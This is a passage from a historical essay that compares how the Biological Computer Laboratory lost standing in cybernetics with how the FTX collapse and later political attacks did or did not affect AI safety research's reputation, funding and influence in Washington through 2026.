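A good test of whether the BCL's people were shunned is how they fared when they applied for something else. Umpleby received his doctorate from Illinois in 1975, as the lab was coming to an end. A few years later the NSF gave him a grant for a project on electronic communication in small research communities. The BCL group was among those that used it, and for three years cyberneticians and systems scientists across the country discussed their ideas by email and computer conference.

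The NSF paid for members of the BCL's network to talk to each other, so it probably didn't regard them as untouchable. But the grant was for a communication experiment, which makes it weaker evidence of whether the agency respected cybernetics. When the grant ran out, universities refused to pay the telephone charges.

After the military coup in Chile in September 1973, von Foerster spent three weeks trying to find Maturana an American post. According to Mai's letter, people talked grandly about helping Chilean refugees, but when asked to offer him a job, they said that he had done nothing in recent years except philosophise, and that they had no use for philosophers. If that was their real reason, they objected to the work itself.

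Umpleby remembers a similar objection to second-order cybernetics. In ECE Illinois' *Conferences remember Biological Computer Laboratory*, he says that scientists in the 1970s strongly resisted the idea of including the observer.

The counterculture also gave the BCL some money and access to recruits when it could no longer get them elsewhere. Frickel and Gross's theory of scientific movements treats both as conditions of success. Many students came to the lab's seminars, and Brand's foundation paid for *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*, which is still a useful introduction to the field. The ties look more like a refuge than a cause of the lab's lost standing, because they grew closest when other support had nearly gone.

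Von Foerster did not seem to want this refuge at first. In December 1972 Mai wrote that he was devastated to find no opportunities for new work. By April 1974 the couple were talking about gradually retreating from "Consumer Society", and they later built a house in the woods near Pescadero, California. *Of Phantom Limbs and Foreign Bodies* (Open Humanities Press, 2013) calls his retirement "unwanted". Mai compared him to an amputee who still felt pain in the missing limb, as he kept trying to answer everyone who wrote to him even though he no longer had a lab to help.

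Even if the counterculture was a refuge for von Foerster at first, it could still have done harm later. Once he had an audience that did not need persuading in the usual way, he had less reason to win over engineers and physiologists. He began to lecture at the Mental Research Institute in Palo Alto through Bateson, and family therapists took up ideas that his scientific peers had rejected. This may have made it harder for second-order cybernetics to return to the sciences, but by then the BCL was closing.

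The counterculture is unlikely to have been a main cause of the decline. The field had split up before its ties to the counterculture existed, and the Air Force funding ended for reasons that had little to do with them. The ties may have had a small effect when the lab was looking for a new sponsor and the university was deciding whether to keep it, but nothing in the surviving letters shows that they did.

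### Cybernetics under other governments

If the American counterculture was the main reason cybernetics lost standing, the field should have fared better in countries without that counterculture. The British cybernetician Stafford Beer wrote in his definition for the 1974 volume that Soviet officials at first treated the subject as an "imperialist device". By the mid-1950s, Soviet mathematical work had become too important internationally to ignore, and officials accepted cybernetics. The government then funded it generously, and some people in the Soviet Union hoped it would provide the theory for running a planned economy.

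These changes had nothing to do with hippies. They also raised the field's standing in the United States, where fear of a Soviet lead had helped create the American Society for Cybernetics. Officials on both sides seem to have cared mostly about what cybernetics could do for the state. This also fits what happened in the United States after 1970, when the Mansfield Amendment required the military to consider how useful its research was to the state, and the BCL could not make a good case for its work.

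The Soviet case is less useful for explaining decline. Müller found few long histories of cybernetics in the Soviet bloc, with Slava Gerovitch's *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* an exception. He describes the field's history in East Germany, which had no *Whole Earth Catalog*, as troubled and broken. But East German science faced pressures that American science did not, so its history shows at most that cybernetics could run into serious difficulty without a counterculture.

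Beer's project in Chile ended even more abruptly. He was helping Salvador Allende's government build a cybernetic system for managing the national economy when the 1973 coup destroyed the project and put his colleagues' lives in danger. Cybernetics had strong official backing in Chile and lost it because the officials lost power.

### Influence without a department

While cybernetics was losing ground as a science, its ideas were reaching far more people. Dubberly and Pangaro cite the historian Fred Turner, who argued that the Macy meetings helped make cybernetics one of the dominant ways of thinking in the postwar period. Turner wrote that Brand valued cybernetics as a framework for ideas and a way of working together, and associated it with communal living. The *Whole Earth Catalog* featured Wiener, McCulloch and the psychiatrist Ross Ashby alongside tools and books for readers who wanted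 to live on their own terms.

Dubberly and Pangaro think cybernetics peaked around 1970 and then declined sharply, with its ideas absorbed into other fields and their origins mostly forgotten. Müller reaches a similar view by looking at language. He thinks cybernetics was among the most successful sciences of the twentieth century, if a science is judged by how many of its terms enter everyday speech. People who have never heard of Wiener talk about feedback and black boxes, and add "cyber" to all sorts of words.

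The counterculture may even have improved the reputation of cybernetics among people who distrusted its military origins. Clarke argues that the counterculture "detoxified" the idea of a system, which many people had associated with command and control. A student who would have avoided an Air Force project might well have read about systems in the *Whole Earth Catalog*. Ties to the counterculture could have raised the field's standing with some of the public even if they lowered it with grant officers.

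In later scholarship, the military tie has arguably damaged cybernetics more than the counterculture tie. The historian Peter Galison traced cybernetics to Wiener's wartime work on shooting down aircraft, and argued that its lethal uses strongly shaped how people received it. Müller thinks many German-speaking scholars then went too far by labelling the whole field a war science. He calls this view stigmatising and objects that many cyberneticians were left-wing, liberal or even anarchist.

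The BCL was mostly forgotten. One visitor reported that ten years after it closed, nobody at the University of Illinois remembered it. Margaret Boden's 1,631-page history of cognitive science never mentions the lab or von Foerster. This looks more like neglect than disgrace, because a notorious lab would have left enemies who still told stories about it.

### Where the missing evidence might be

The excerpts from hostile reviews come from von Foerster's own papers, which contain only what the agencies sent him. Historians could learn more from the NSF's internal records on the 1972 proposal, if they survive, especially from any notes in which officials compared it with rival projects or explained the refusal to each other. People are more likely to mention a student catalogue in a private memo than in a report the applicant will read.

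The University of Illinois holds a file on the lab's contracts and conferences from 1946 to 1973. Its library's online collection, *The Cybernetics Thought Collective (Digital Surrogates)*, includes many of von Foerster's papers, among them letters about the BCL and about alternative living. The most useful documents would be older reviews of the lab's successful proposals. If reviewers were already calling its work vague in 1964, the counterculture isn't needed to explain their complaints in 1972. If they praised similar work before the catalogue appeared and criticized it afterwards, the ties would look much more important.

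The university's account is probably in the papers of Jordan and the other administrators. A letter in which an administrator cited the hearing as a reason not to replace von Foerster would be strong evidence of shunning, while one in which an administrator complained about the cost of the lab would be evidence against it.

Even a complete file on the BCL would not show what would have happened to a similar lab without ties to the counterculture. Wooster and Swanson supported research at several universities, and their other grantees lost the same sponsor at the same time. A historian could check which of them found new funding in the 1970s. If most of the groups without such ties survived and the BCL did not, its ties or its ideas must have put sponsors off, and the reviews could help show which. If most of those groups closed too, the heuristics course probably made little difference.

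## Whether the FTX collapse cost AI safety its standing

Historians of cybernetics have to guess what grant officers thought of von Foerster's students. The effect of FTX's collapse on AI safety's standing is easier to study because the collapse, like a retraction, happened on a known date, 11 November 2022, and did not change the content of other people's research.

Four days after the bankruptcy, Kahn (2022) warned in *Why Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research* that if effective altruism fell into disrepute, AI safety might have much less money and disillusioned students might choose other careers. Enough time has passed to check both predictions, at least roughly.

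### What FTX paid for

The FTX Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's fund for improving humanity's long-term prospects, opened in February 2022. By early summer it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI accounted for 76 of them but only $20 million, or 15% of the money. Projects to build up effective altruism received $34 million.

The fund gave more than a hundred people budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars, from which they could recommend grants to others. It usually responded to their recommendations within 72 hours. The fund expected them to know of promising projects that its own staff had never heard of. Sixty of the 76 AI grants came this way, which means that much of the money reached researchers through personal networks, a very direct subculture tie.

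A copy of the fund's list, *ftx grants*, includes $5 million for Ought, which was building a research assistant from a language model, and $490,000 for a summer programme for machine learning safety scholars. Kahn also mentions prizes at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for work on detecting dangerous behaviour in neural networks. Nover reports in *Hard Numbers* that Bankman-Fried gave $6.5 million to the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit.

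Most of FTX's AI funding was an investment in Anthropic. Kahn reports that Bankman-Fried led a $580 million funding round for the company, and Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* says FTX paid $500 million for a stake of about 8%. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* cites a New York Times count of more than $530 million that FTX had given or promised to over 70 AI-related organisations. Excluding Anthropic, the others account for only about $30 million, so the total greatly overstates how much AI safety research depended on FTX.

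The personal ties were stronger than the financial ones. Kahn notes that the Future Fund's chief executive and advisers were all prominent in effective altruism. An outsider who heard that a fraudster had funded AI safety research would also have heard that the researchers' friends had helped him choose which researchers to fund.

### Lost money

On the day FTX went bankrupt, the Future Fund's team resigned and said it probably could not honour most of its grants. The American Bankruptcy Institute (2023) cites a Reuters report that some researchers at top universities never got the money they expected, while others tried to repay their grants without waiting for an order to do so. FTX's new managers also looked into recovering the $6.5 million from the Center for AI Safety.

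These losses are little evidence of damage to reputation. A researcher whose grant disappears loses money whatever people think of him, and someone who hurries to repay a grant may only be afraid of a lawsuit. The lost money mainly hurts FTX's own grantees, and the harm ends if another donor replaces it. Damage to the field's reputation would also hurt groups that never took money from FTX, and it would make new donors harder to find.

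AI safety researchers had hoped for much more money than they had received. The fund had promised to give away as much as $1 billion a year. If it had done so and AI's share had stayed at 15%, the field would have received $150 million a year. At that rate, the fund would have needed less than a year and a half to match everything Open Philanthropy had given for potential risks from AI by the end of 2021. If AI safety grew more slowly after 2022 than people had expected, the loss of this donor could explain it without any damage to the field's reputation. But the promise rested on a fraud, so it is misleading to count all of that money as something the field once had.

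Anthropic came out of the collapse well. It kept the $500 million FTX had invested, and FTX's bankruptcy managers sold the shares to help repay creditors. They raised $884 million in March 2024 and another $452 million later. crypto.news' *FTX sells remaining Anthropic shares for $452m* reports that a company associated with the United Arab Emirates' sovereign wealth fund bought nearly $500 million worth in the first sale. Funds managed by Fidelity also bought some. The American Bankruptcy Institute notes that Amazon had already agreed in autumn 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and Google up to $2 billion.

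Amazon invested in Anthropic, the company that took most of FTX's money, which suggests that companies were not shunning everyone connected with FTX. But they wanted Anthropic's models, so the investment is weak evidence of what Amazon's executives think of AI safety research. Still, it fits how company scientists behaved in the retraction studies.

### What effective altruists thought

Effective altruism had more at stake than AI safety. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to the movement, was already surveying effective altruists when FTX failed, and in December 2022 it added questions about the crisis. The 1,312 people who answered them rated their satisfaction with the community, on a scale of one to ten, about half a point lower than they remembered it being at the start of November. A second estimate, based on when people had filled in the main survey, put the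 fall at between half a point and one point.

That drop is larger than it may sound, because people who would give a community three out of ten have mostly left it, so nearly all the answers come from the top of the scale. Of the 951 people who gave ratings for both dates, 43% were less satisfied after the collapse and 4% were more satisfied.

Thirty-one per cent of respondents said they had substantially lost trust in effective altruism's leaders or public figures, and 38% were less likely to associate with the movement. Fewer, 25%, said the crisis had given them concerns about its principles. Respondents mostly blamed people and organisations and still believed in the ideas.

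Respondents who gave high priority to AI and other long-term risks had fewer concerns after the FTX collapse, while those who gave high priority to global poverty and mental health had more. If the scandal drove people out of effective altruism, it probably drove out relatively few who would have gone on to work on AI. People who had already left by December were less likely to answer the survey, so this might not hold for them.

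Rethink Priorities surveyed the community again a year later, but only 398 people answered. Average satisfaction had fallen further, from 6.99 to 6.77. But respondents remembered being even less satisfied shortly after the collapse. Their memories may have been wrong, or satisfaction may have kept falling after December 2022, as more details came out, and then partly recovered.

By then FTX was only one complaint among many. Of the people who gave reasons for being dissatisfied, 13% named it as a very important one, and 16% said the same about the movement's heavy focus on AI, extinction risks or longtermism. So some effective altruists thought AI safety was damaging their movement, while outsiders were asking about the opposite effect.

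In the same survey, 31% said they had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas, and only 6% had permanently stopped promoting them, so many respondents evidently saw the name as the liability.

### What effective altruists did

Behaviour changed more than attitudes. In October 2023 an effective altruist compiled the movement's public statistics and found a clear turning point when FTX collapsed. The EA newsletter had gained an average of 289 subscribers a month since June 2020, but from December 2022 it lost an average of 153 a month.

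New pledges to Giving What We Can were down about 70% from 2022. EA Funds, which passes donations on to charities and projects, had more donors each month than a year earlier from its opening in 2017 until December 2022. By September 2023, it had about 20% fewer donors than a year before.

Part of this could be another effect of lost money. A newsletter loses readers when people unsubscribe in disgust, but it also grows more slowly when it has less to spend on advertising, and the public figures show only the net change. Pledges might have fallen in 2023 anyway, because *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill's book on longtermism, had received a great deal of publicity in 2022. The book is a poor explanation for the newsletter figures, because the newsletter's steady growth had begun two years before the book came out.

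The movement had other scandals in 2023, including one over sexual misconduct, so nobody can say exactly how much of the decline FTX caused. But the timing is striking, and several independent measures began to fall at once.

80,000 Hours gives career advice and has long encouraged people to work on AI risk. Its figures showed no large effect from the FTX collapse. This matters more for AI safety than the newsletter does, because the field needs people looking for jobs more than it needs people reading about charity.

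The retraction studies suggested that damage to reputation would grow with time and fall most heavily on those closest to the offender. Effective altruism roughly fits this pattern. Its reputation kept declining for at least a year, and in both surveys its members trusted the Centre for Effective Altruism, where Bankman-Fried had once worked, less than 80,000 Hours or Open Philanthropy. But the Centre had other critics, and may have been less trusted before the collapse too.

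### What students and the public had heard

Few outsiders seem to have connected effective altruism with FTX, mainly because few had heard of effective altruism. Rethink Priorities surveyed university students between November 2022 and February 2023 and found 233 who had heard of it. According to one summary, 13 of them (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried, while another account gives 18 (7.7%). The higher figure includes students who alluded to the scandal indirectly, which probably explains the difference.

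The students answered questions about what they thought effective altruism meant and how they had heard of it, so neither figure measures how many of them thought less of the movement. A student could answer "giving to charity efficiently" and still have been put off by the fraud. As one effective altruist suggested, asking students directly whether they had any concerns about the movement would have been better.

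Surveys of the American public in February and March 2023 gave similar results. About 99% of people who knew of effective altruism did not mention FTX, and their attitudes to the movement were still positive, perhaps slightly more so than before the collapse. Attitudes among those who also knew about FTX were about 1.5 standard deviations worse. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the average person in that group would be less favourable than roughly 93% of the others.

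But that estimate is very uncertain, because so few people knew of both. It also doesn't show that FTX changed their minds, since people who already disliked effective altruism would have enjoyed the story more and remembered it better.

These surveys suggest that the tie to effective altruism did the most harm among people who knew about it. People who had never heard of effective altruism could not hold it against AI safety. Professors, journalists and congressional staff were much more likely to have heard of both, but there are too few of them for a survey of the public to measure their views.

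### AI safety kept growing

The growth in the number of people working on AI safety gives little support to Kahn's prediction about students. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field had the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, an increase of about 40% a year.

Technical research doubled, from 300 to 600, while other work, such as governance and advocacy, grew from 100 to 500. If FTX had made the field disreputable, one might expect technical research to have grown faster, because advocates need other people to be willing to meet with them, while programmers can work without anyone's approval.

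These figures are rough. A commenter on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* thought it missed dozens of organisations that did at least some work on AI safety. The analysis also compares two counts made three years apart, so if the 2025 search was more thorough, growth would look faster than it was. But only a very large error could make a field that shrank appear to have nearly tripled.

Headcount is a limited measure of standing. A loyal donor such as Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, was never likely to drop AI safety over FTX, so hiring could continue even if the field lost standing. A field can also triple in size while its best potential recruits turn down its jobs.

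Grants from outside the old circle of donors are better evidence. In July 2025 UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, launched the Alignment Project with over £15 million from a coalition that included a Canadian government institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. The total has since risen to £27 million, more than the Future Fund had given for AI in its first few months, and the project has announced its first 60 grants. Governments can be cautious about scandal, and the British government evidently thought alignment research was respectable enough for public money.

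The Center for AI Safety, which had taken $6.5 million from Bankman-Fried, also attracted prominent supporters soon after the collapse. In 2023 AI experts and public figures signed its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which said that reducing that risk should be a global priority. Signing took little effort, but anyone worried about being associated with FTX would have wanted to keep their name off it. Some signatories may not have known about the money. Nover wrote about the attempt to recover it during Bankman-Fried's trial, after the statement had come out.

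### What machine learning researchers wanted

The best before-and-after evidence on fellow researchers' views comes from AI Impacts, a project led by Katja Grace that surveys people who publish at the main AI conferences. It ran one survey in the summer of 2022, a few months before FTX failed, and another in October 2023.

AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers before and after FTX collapsed, asking both times how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with how much it currently did. The five possible answers ranged from "much less" to "much more". In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), 69% chose "more" or "much more", up from 49% in 2016. After the collapse, the share was 70%. About a third chose "much more" in both the 2022 survey and the later one.

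FTX therefore doesn't seem to have turned many researchers against the field's aims. The surveys had 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. Even if all of them answered this question, chance alone could shift the difference between the two results by almost four percentage points either way. If support had fallen by 5.7%, as citations to papers near a retraction did, the drop would be about four points. The surveys can rule out a collapse in support but are too small to reliably detect a drop of that size.

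The samples also differed. The 2022 survey covered authors from two conferences or journals and the 2023 survey covered six, so a change in the mix of researchers could hide a change in opinion. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe how they tried to measure and reduce bias in who took part in the 2023 survey. The Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published it, as it had the 2016 survey, which is a small sign that AI Impacts itself was not being shunned.

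Grace's own ties to the rationalist community are a reason for some caution. If the FTX collapse had made some researchers contemptuous of the community, they might have deleted her invitation, and the survey would have missed the people whose opinions had changed. But they would have had to recognise her name or her project's, and many machine learning researchers probably don't.

A larger problem is that the result doesn't show that researchers respected the people studying AI safety, only that they still wanted it studied after FTX. The 70% would include a researcher who wanted much more AI safety research because she thought the existing work was poor and the people doing it were cranks.

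AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business publication Portfolio, reports that the project invited 19,874 people, about 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after it removed those invited by mistake. The survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the conferences it drew names from.

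In 2024, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, up from 5% in 2023. AI Impacts had noticed in 2022 that the middle of the distribution lay close to the boundary between answers of 5% and answers of 10%, so a small shift could double the median. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run effect. In 2024, 51% gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a comparable loss of power, though the questions were not identical.

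So the worry did not fade after FTX, even if it grew less than the medians suggest. It had also spread to leading AI researchers. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, some at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind and others at universities such as Princeton and Stanford. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The fear is that AI systems would build better AI systems, which would then build still better ones.

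This fear was once closely associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky and his readers, and nearly all of the 25 must have known that. But they were a small group, chosen for their prominence, and the academics among them were more sceptical about explosive growth than the company researchers. Academics are also the people whose respect the field would most have needed to keep if FTX had hurt its standing.

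### Nineteen days

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nineteen days after FTX went bankrupt. Hardly anyone hires researchers or admits students in late November, so there is almost no period in which we can observe the effect of FTX's collapse on AI safety separately from the effect of ChatGPT. Nearly every later figure combines the two.

AI safety could therefore have grown quickly and still be smaller than it would have been without the FTX collapse. Suppose the field would have grown by 50% a year after ChatGPT if FTX had never failed. It would then have had about 1,350 workers in 2025, compared with the 1,100 it probably did have. The collapse would have left the field with 250 fewer people, a loss of nearly a fifth of its potential size.

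The AI Impacts surveys have the same difficulty. In 2022 researchers expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2059, and in 2023 they expected them by 2047. People who expect such machines twelve years sooner might want more safety research. The share who did barely changed, so the release of ChatGPT could have raised it while the FTX collapse lowered it.

This is possible, but the earlier surveys make it less convincing. Between 2016 and 2022 the expected date hardly changed, from 2061 to 2059, while the share wanting more safety research rose by twenty points, so that rise wasn't caused by a belief that powerful AI was coming much sooner. The question is also about priority compared with the present. Safety research was getting more attention by October 2023, so a researcher who still answered "more" wanted a higher level than before.

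Comparing AI safety with another field would help more, because anything that affected both would cancel out. The obvious choice is AI ethics, the study of harms such as discrimination by existing systems. It also benefited from the interest in ChatGPT, but it had few ties to Bankman-Fried. If applications to AI ethics programmes had grown much faster than applications to AI safety programmes after 2022, that would be a reason to suspect that AI safety had lost standing and that the interest in ChatGPT had hidden the loss. Someone could probably collect these numbers from universities and training programmes.

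Effective altruism's other causes went through the FTX scandal without benefiting much from ChatGPT's release. Their trouble is the main reason to think AI safety would have suffered somewhat if ChatGPT had come out a year later. But AI safety also had some protection apart from ChatGPT, because the effective altruists most interested in AI were the least troubled by FTX, and the careers organisation that encouraged them kept working normally.

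AI safety probably lost money and perhaps some recruits when FTX collapsed, but any lasting loss of standing was probably too small to stop the field's growth. There is much stronger evidence that effective altruism lost standing with its own members.

### The researchers nobody asked

In a June 2023 discussion among effective altruists, one pointed out that the surveys had missed people who were likely to know about the movement without belonging to it, such as machine learning researchers, academics at leading universities and people in Bay Area technology companies. He guessed that their opinion of effective altruism might have fallen much further than that of the public, who had barely heard of it, or of its members, who were bound to be fairly loyal. The person who had compiled the surveys agreed that this would be useful to know but had heard of no plan to find out.

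No published survey on whether the FTX collapse hurt AI safety's standing seems to have covered the people who review papers, supervise students and sit on hiring committees. Those roles make them the audience that matters most for scientific standing.

Opinions of AI safety already differed before FTX collapsed. In November 2022 Kahn described a division between AI safety and AI ethics that was "increasingly entrenched and bitter". The division had come to involve race and gender, since most prominent safety researchers were white men, while AI ethics probably had more women and people of colour than other areas of AI research. Many people in AI ethics would have been happy to see money and talent move from hypothetical dangers to harms that were already happening.

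Kahn thought they were partly right. He doubted that dangerously powerful AI was imminent, but he thought the two groups should have been natural allies because both wanted AI systems to do only what people intended.

AI ethics and AI safety researchers were already bitterly divided when FTX collapsed, so the collapse cannot have caused the division. AI ethics researchers who thought AI safety was a distraction already had little respect for it, so their later criticism is weak evidence that the collapse damaged its standing. The scandal did give them a new argument, which Shazeda Ahmed used against professors who had taken Future Fund grants. If that argument changed any minds, it was probably among researchers who had not yet taken a side.

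It would not be hard to test whether the FTX collapse cost AI safety its standing. A survey of 524 machine learning authors has already measured how far they trust technology companies, national militaries and international organisations, and a new one could add effective altruism to the list. A better test would be to send reviewers the same AI safety paper, with a government agency named as the funder on the first page for half of them and an effective altruist foundation for the other half. If the second group rated the methods lower, they would be discounting the work, whereas if they rated the methods the same but were less willing to hire the author, they would be objecting to the author's associates.

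## Whether later controversies cost AI safety its influence on companies and governments

FTX's collapse did not keep AI safety's supporters out of Washington. Within a year, people paid by effective altruist donors were working in Senate offices and federal agencies. As officials and companies started taking the field's advice, opponents began to attack its ties to effective altruism.

Influence doesn't always follow scientific standing. An official may follow advice from people he finds odd, or ignore people he respects because their advice is inconvenient. If an attack reduced AI safety's influence, the people it targeted should have lost posts, money or access, or policy should have moved away from what they wanted, though these changes could also have had other causes.

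### Fellows in the Senate

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The article was about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that pays technology specialists to work in government. Open Philanthropy had effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had three main allies on AI legislation, and a Horizon fellow worked on AI or biosecurity in each of their offices.

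Open Philanthropy had also given $97 million to a technology think tank at Georgetown University. That spring it gave more than $15 million to the RAND Corporation, a much older think tank that does research for the government. In April a RAND scientist, Jeff Alstott, circulated a plan for licensing advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, and he asked recipients to keep it off the public internet.

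The critics who spoke to Politico thought AI safety had too much influence and had gained it through money. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that Congress would neglect bias and misinformation in existing systems and pass licensing rules that protected OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors. Tim Stretton, of a government watchdog group, saw a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had links to both companies.

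Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that it did not screen fellows for belief in long-term risks or choose their offices. But a 2022 Open Philanthropy document said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophes, while also valuing ideological diversity. Open Philanthropy's spokesman argued that strict rules would burden the biggest companies most.

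Both sides agreed that Congress had too few staff who understood technology. The fellows filled that gap, and a 1970 law allowed non-profits to pay them. Effective altruist money therefore gave AI safety access that it might not otherwise have had, and any later damage from the tie has to be weighed against that access.

The article had little visible effect at first. None of the offices that answered Politico disowned its fellow, and the Senate Commerce Committee had already hired its fellow full-time. On 30 October, President Biden issued an executive order that required developers of powerful models to report their training and safety tests to the government. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz later cited another Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts for the order. Most of that work was presumably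 finished before the article on Horizon appeared, so the order does not show that officials had read about the ties and didn't care.

### OpenAI's board

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned later that month with a new board. Tasha McCauley, a RAND researcher whom Cruz called an "effective altruism advocate", was among the directors who left.

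This was a loss of influence, because someone close to effective altruism no longer had a direct say in running a leading AI company. But it followed a struggle for control, and a chief executive who survives an attempt to remove him will want different directors, whatever the old ones believed.

Altman also did not start avoiding everyone with such ties. In September 2026 he endorsed a call to slow AI development from Dario Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, had especially close links to effective altruism.

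### The standards agency

Biden's order gave much of the work of setting AI safety standards to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. In November 2023, the government founded the US AI Safety Institute within NIST. In mid-December, members of the House Science Committee from both parties complained to NIST about research grants planned for the new institute.

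According to VentureBeat, the members objected to a lack of transparency and to NIST's failure to announce a competitive process. RAND was a possible recipient. The members also doubted the research itself. A WIRED story about the letter, reposted by AIPressRoom, quotes them as saying that experts had "significant disagreement" over how to define and measure safety problems.

The letter's remarks about research quality would have made sense even if AI safety had no ties to effective altruism, because tests for a new technology are often unreliable and a measurement agency has good reason to worry about that. On December 19, NIST asked outside experts for advice on testing AI models, though this may have been unrelated to the letter.

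In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, a researcher known for his links to effective altruism. They reportedly feared that these links could compromise the institute's objectivity, and they also objected to a rushed hiring process. The story relied on at least two anonymous sources. VentureBeat said they had direct knowledge of the situation but did not say that they worked at NIST.

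Divyansh Kaushik, of the Federation of American Scientists, told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for some of the institute's tasks, such as assessing chemical and biological dangers. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo then appointed him head of AI safety, despite the staff's reported objections.

### Changing governments

Cruz wrote his letter in September 2024, when he was the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. He wanted RAND to explain its part in Biden's order and noted that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million the year before. His main complaint was that the administration would use AI safety rules to censor Americans, as he believed it had done on social media. He mentioned effective altruism only in passing.

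Cruz also wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of OpenAI and Anthropic. Its money came mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The mistake shows that the ties that mattered to him were to large technology companies and a Democratic White House.

President Trump revoked Biden's order within days of returning to office in January 2025. Soon afterward, Fortune (2025) reported that planned layoffs might end the AI Safety Institute, because most of its staff were new hires on probation. The layoffs also threatened the NIST staff who administered semiconductor subsidies, so officials had not singled out AI safety.

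Vice President JD Vance declared that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, he also suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush their competitors. Raji had earlier made nearly the same charge from the other side of politics, though she wanted Congress to deal with the harms of existing systems.

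AI safety kept some Republican support even then. In May 2025 the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House China Committee (2025) urged the Commerce Department to give the institute a larger role in countering Chinese AI. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, published that November, describes a similar alliance between national security hawks and effective altruists, who both tended to support export controls. The article criticizes Horizon's links to effective altruism, but hawks could evidently agree with the movement about chips without sharing its philosophy.

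In early 2025 prosecutors also charged several people linked to the "Zizians", a fringe group that had come out of the rationalist community, over violent deaths, including that of a US Border Patrol agent. Fox News, Fortune and the Stanford Review did not mention the group when they later wrote about the supposed power of effective altruists, although alleged killings might be expected to do more damage by association than a donor's fraud. Opponents seem to have found it more useful to talk about money and government posts.

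### The charge of infiltration

In September 2025 Fox News presented RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, as a possible obstacle to Trump's AI policy. The main accuser was an unnamed former Defense Department official, who said Matheny had deliberately placed people with his "AI-doomerism worldview" in government and among its contractors.

There was better evidence for part of this. In a 2017 speech, Matheny had urged effective altruists to take government jobs and said that even "fairly junior positions" could have great influence. He clearly saw government posts as a way to promote the movement's aims, though many movements give their members similar advice, and it is not improper for a civil servant to have a philosophy.

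RAND replied that he valued a wide range of views and that it did not approach AI through the lens of "existential threat". It also stressed its work on subjects in Trump's AI plan, such as secure data centres and energy. RAND seems to have been trying to keep its influence by emphasising what the new government wanted. Its main loss was the revocation of the order it had helped to write. That came eight months before the Fox News article, so the election explains it better than the article does.

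### "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Two months later David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, expanded the accusation, claiming that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had spent $1 billion turning Americans against AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organisations working on existential risk and traced much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried.

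The funding was concentrated, but Sacks also needed to show that it had changed public opinion. He cited polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. China and the United States differ in many ways besides their donors, so a comparison with other rich democracies, where effective altruists have spent less, would be a better test.

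Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs, rather than the dangers the billionaires talk about. If the billionaires' money had created the public's fears, the two sets of concerns would probably match more closely. Adelstein also thought the hundreds of groups on Weiss-Blatt's map shared a vocabulary without necessarily coordinating, while Weiss-Blatt saw a movement run from the top down. Both could be partly right, since groups that never speak to each other may still adjust their plans to suit the same donor.

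Sacks's campaign does not seem to have settled government policy. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that he left his post early in 2026 for the president's science advisory council. According to the article, an official at the National Economic Council carried on his work and his effort to override state AI laws. That effort is some evidence of influence, because the administration would have had little need to stop the states if they had no interest in regulating AI.

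Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that by May the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful models. Such models could find security flaws very quickly, and Anthropic had withheld one of them, Mythos, from the public over safety concerns. In June the administration issued an executive order and a national security memorandum. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) interprets them as a more cautious approach.

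In August, the executive order led to a voluntary framework for testing models before release. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* reports that safety advocates and opponents of regulation both disliked it. Still, an administration that had mocked safety concerns was now moving towards testing, which AI safety researchers had long wanted. Officials probably cared more about what Mythos could do than about who had warned them about such models.

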